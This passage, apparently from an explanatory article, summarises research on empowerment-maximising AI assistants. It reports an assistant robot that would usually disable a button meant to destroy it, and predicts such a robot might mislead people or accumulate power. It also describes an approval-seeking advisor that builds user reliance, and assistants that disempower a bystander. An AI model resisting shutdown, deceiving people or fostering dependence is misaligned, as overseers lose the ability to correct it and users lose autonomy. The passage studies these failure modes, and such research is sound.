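| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that infers goals had the highest rate of disempowering the bystander. The assistants that maximise empowerment had lower rates, and the differences between the two types were statistically significant in the last two rows. But the empowerment maximisers still disempowered the bystander in at least a quarter of the layouts. The rates don't measure how large the losses were.

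Some of the losses came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. Freeing the bystander never helped the user, so the assistant left the box there, whereas a random assistant would sometimes have moved it. In another layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

Yang and colleagues think the assistant that maximised empowerment rarely froze the bystander because its calculation already treated the bystander's moves as random. If this hypothesis is right, the good result depends on how the program estimates empowerment. A bystander who gets in the user's way adds noise to the results of the user's actions. Freezing the bystander removes this noise, so an estimate that included this effect could favour freezing, just as an empowerment maximiser favours predictable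 surroundings for itself.

One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Somebody also has to decide how much each person's empowerment counts, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do.

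### An objective with caution built in

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham address that decision directly in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They replace channel capacity with a measure of how many goals a person can attain:

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Here $C_g$ is the probability that person h attains goal g, discounted for delay, and ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power. The robot then combines everyone's power into

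$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

They explicitly build in aversion to inequality through an axiom that requires total power to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. This makes ξ positive. They chose such a strong requirement because their main worry is human disempowerment. With ξ = 3, for example, it is never acceptable to take a person's last bit of choice to give more power to seven others who have 1 bit each, however much they would gain.

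Aversion to risk is explicit too, but here the axioms leave the choice open. They would also allow a robot that is neutral about uncertainty or attracted to it. Heitzig and Potham choose the averse form because they want to give the robot an incentive to reduce uncertainty:

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-\rho T}\big],\qquad \rho>0$$

T is the total power along one possible future. Suppose a robot can either leave one person with 8 attainable goals or flip a coin that leaves the person with 64 or only one. If ξ, ρ and the corresponding parameter for time are all 1, and only the power after the gamble counts, the certain option is worth 3 bits and the coin flip 0.98. However many goals the person could win, the coin flip would never be worth more than 1 bit. The robot would never give up the certain option for a gamble with more than a 12.5 per cent chance of leaving this person with only one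 goal, whereas an ordinary empowerment maximiser has no fixed limit of this kind.

The robot is also built to allow for errors in its model. It usually, but not always, takes the action with the highest score, because an action may only seem empowering. It takes human error into account too. In one worked example, where people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once before it acts. A robot that maximised the person's channel capacity would ignore such mistakes and have no reason to ask.

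Even this robot doesn't fully solve the shutdown problem. A working pause button gives a person one more choice, so the robot usually leaves it enabled, unless it expects people to press it too often or to lose too much without its help. But it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would then lose its help permanently. In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. By Heitzig and Potham's approximation, the robot would leave the destroy button working only if it expected someone to press it less than about once in 1,000 steps. The robot protects itself so that it can keep helping people, but someone trying to destroy it would face the same resistance.

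Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance if it alone could understand its own research, and that it might mislead people when false beliefs would help them coordinate. These predictions are informal, and the results on buttons and confirmation come from small theoretical models. Heitzig and Potham plan to test the approach in a separate paper.

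### When people's options depend on the assistant

People can also lose power to an assistant while seeming to gain options. For example, a person who can reach 4 places alone and 64 with a robot's help has 6 bits of empowerment as long as the robot cooperates, but only 2 bits if it doesn't.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, therefore defines a person's power by what the person can guarantee whatever the AI does. He considers an AI that can only give advice. If ε is the proportion of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, it changes as

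$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and no fading, someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice 65 per cent of the time after ten messages. Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases what the person can guarantee and may reduce it, provided that the AI is able to recommend anything the person could have done anyway.

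His advisor earns reward for approval in each round, so it seeks influence as a means to approval when its horizon is long enough. In his example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own.

Heitzig and Potham propose a partial remedy for people's dependence on a robot. A designer could make the robot assume that, at every step, it has a small chance of breaking down or of turning against human power. A robot planning for its own failure would have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.
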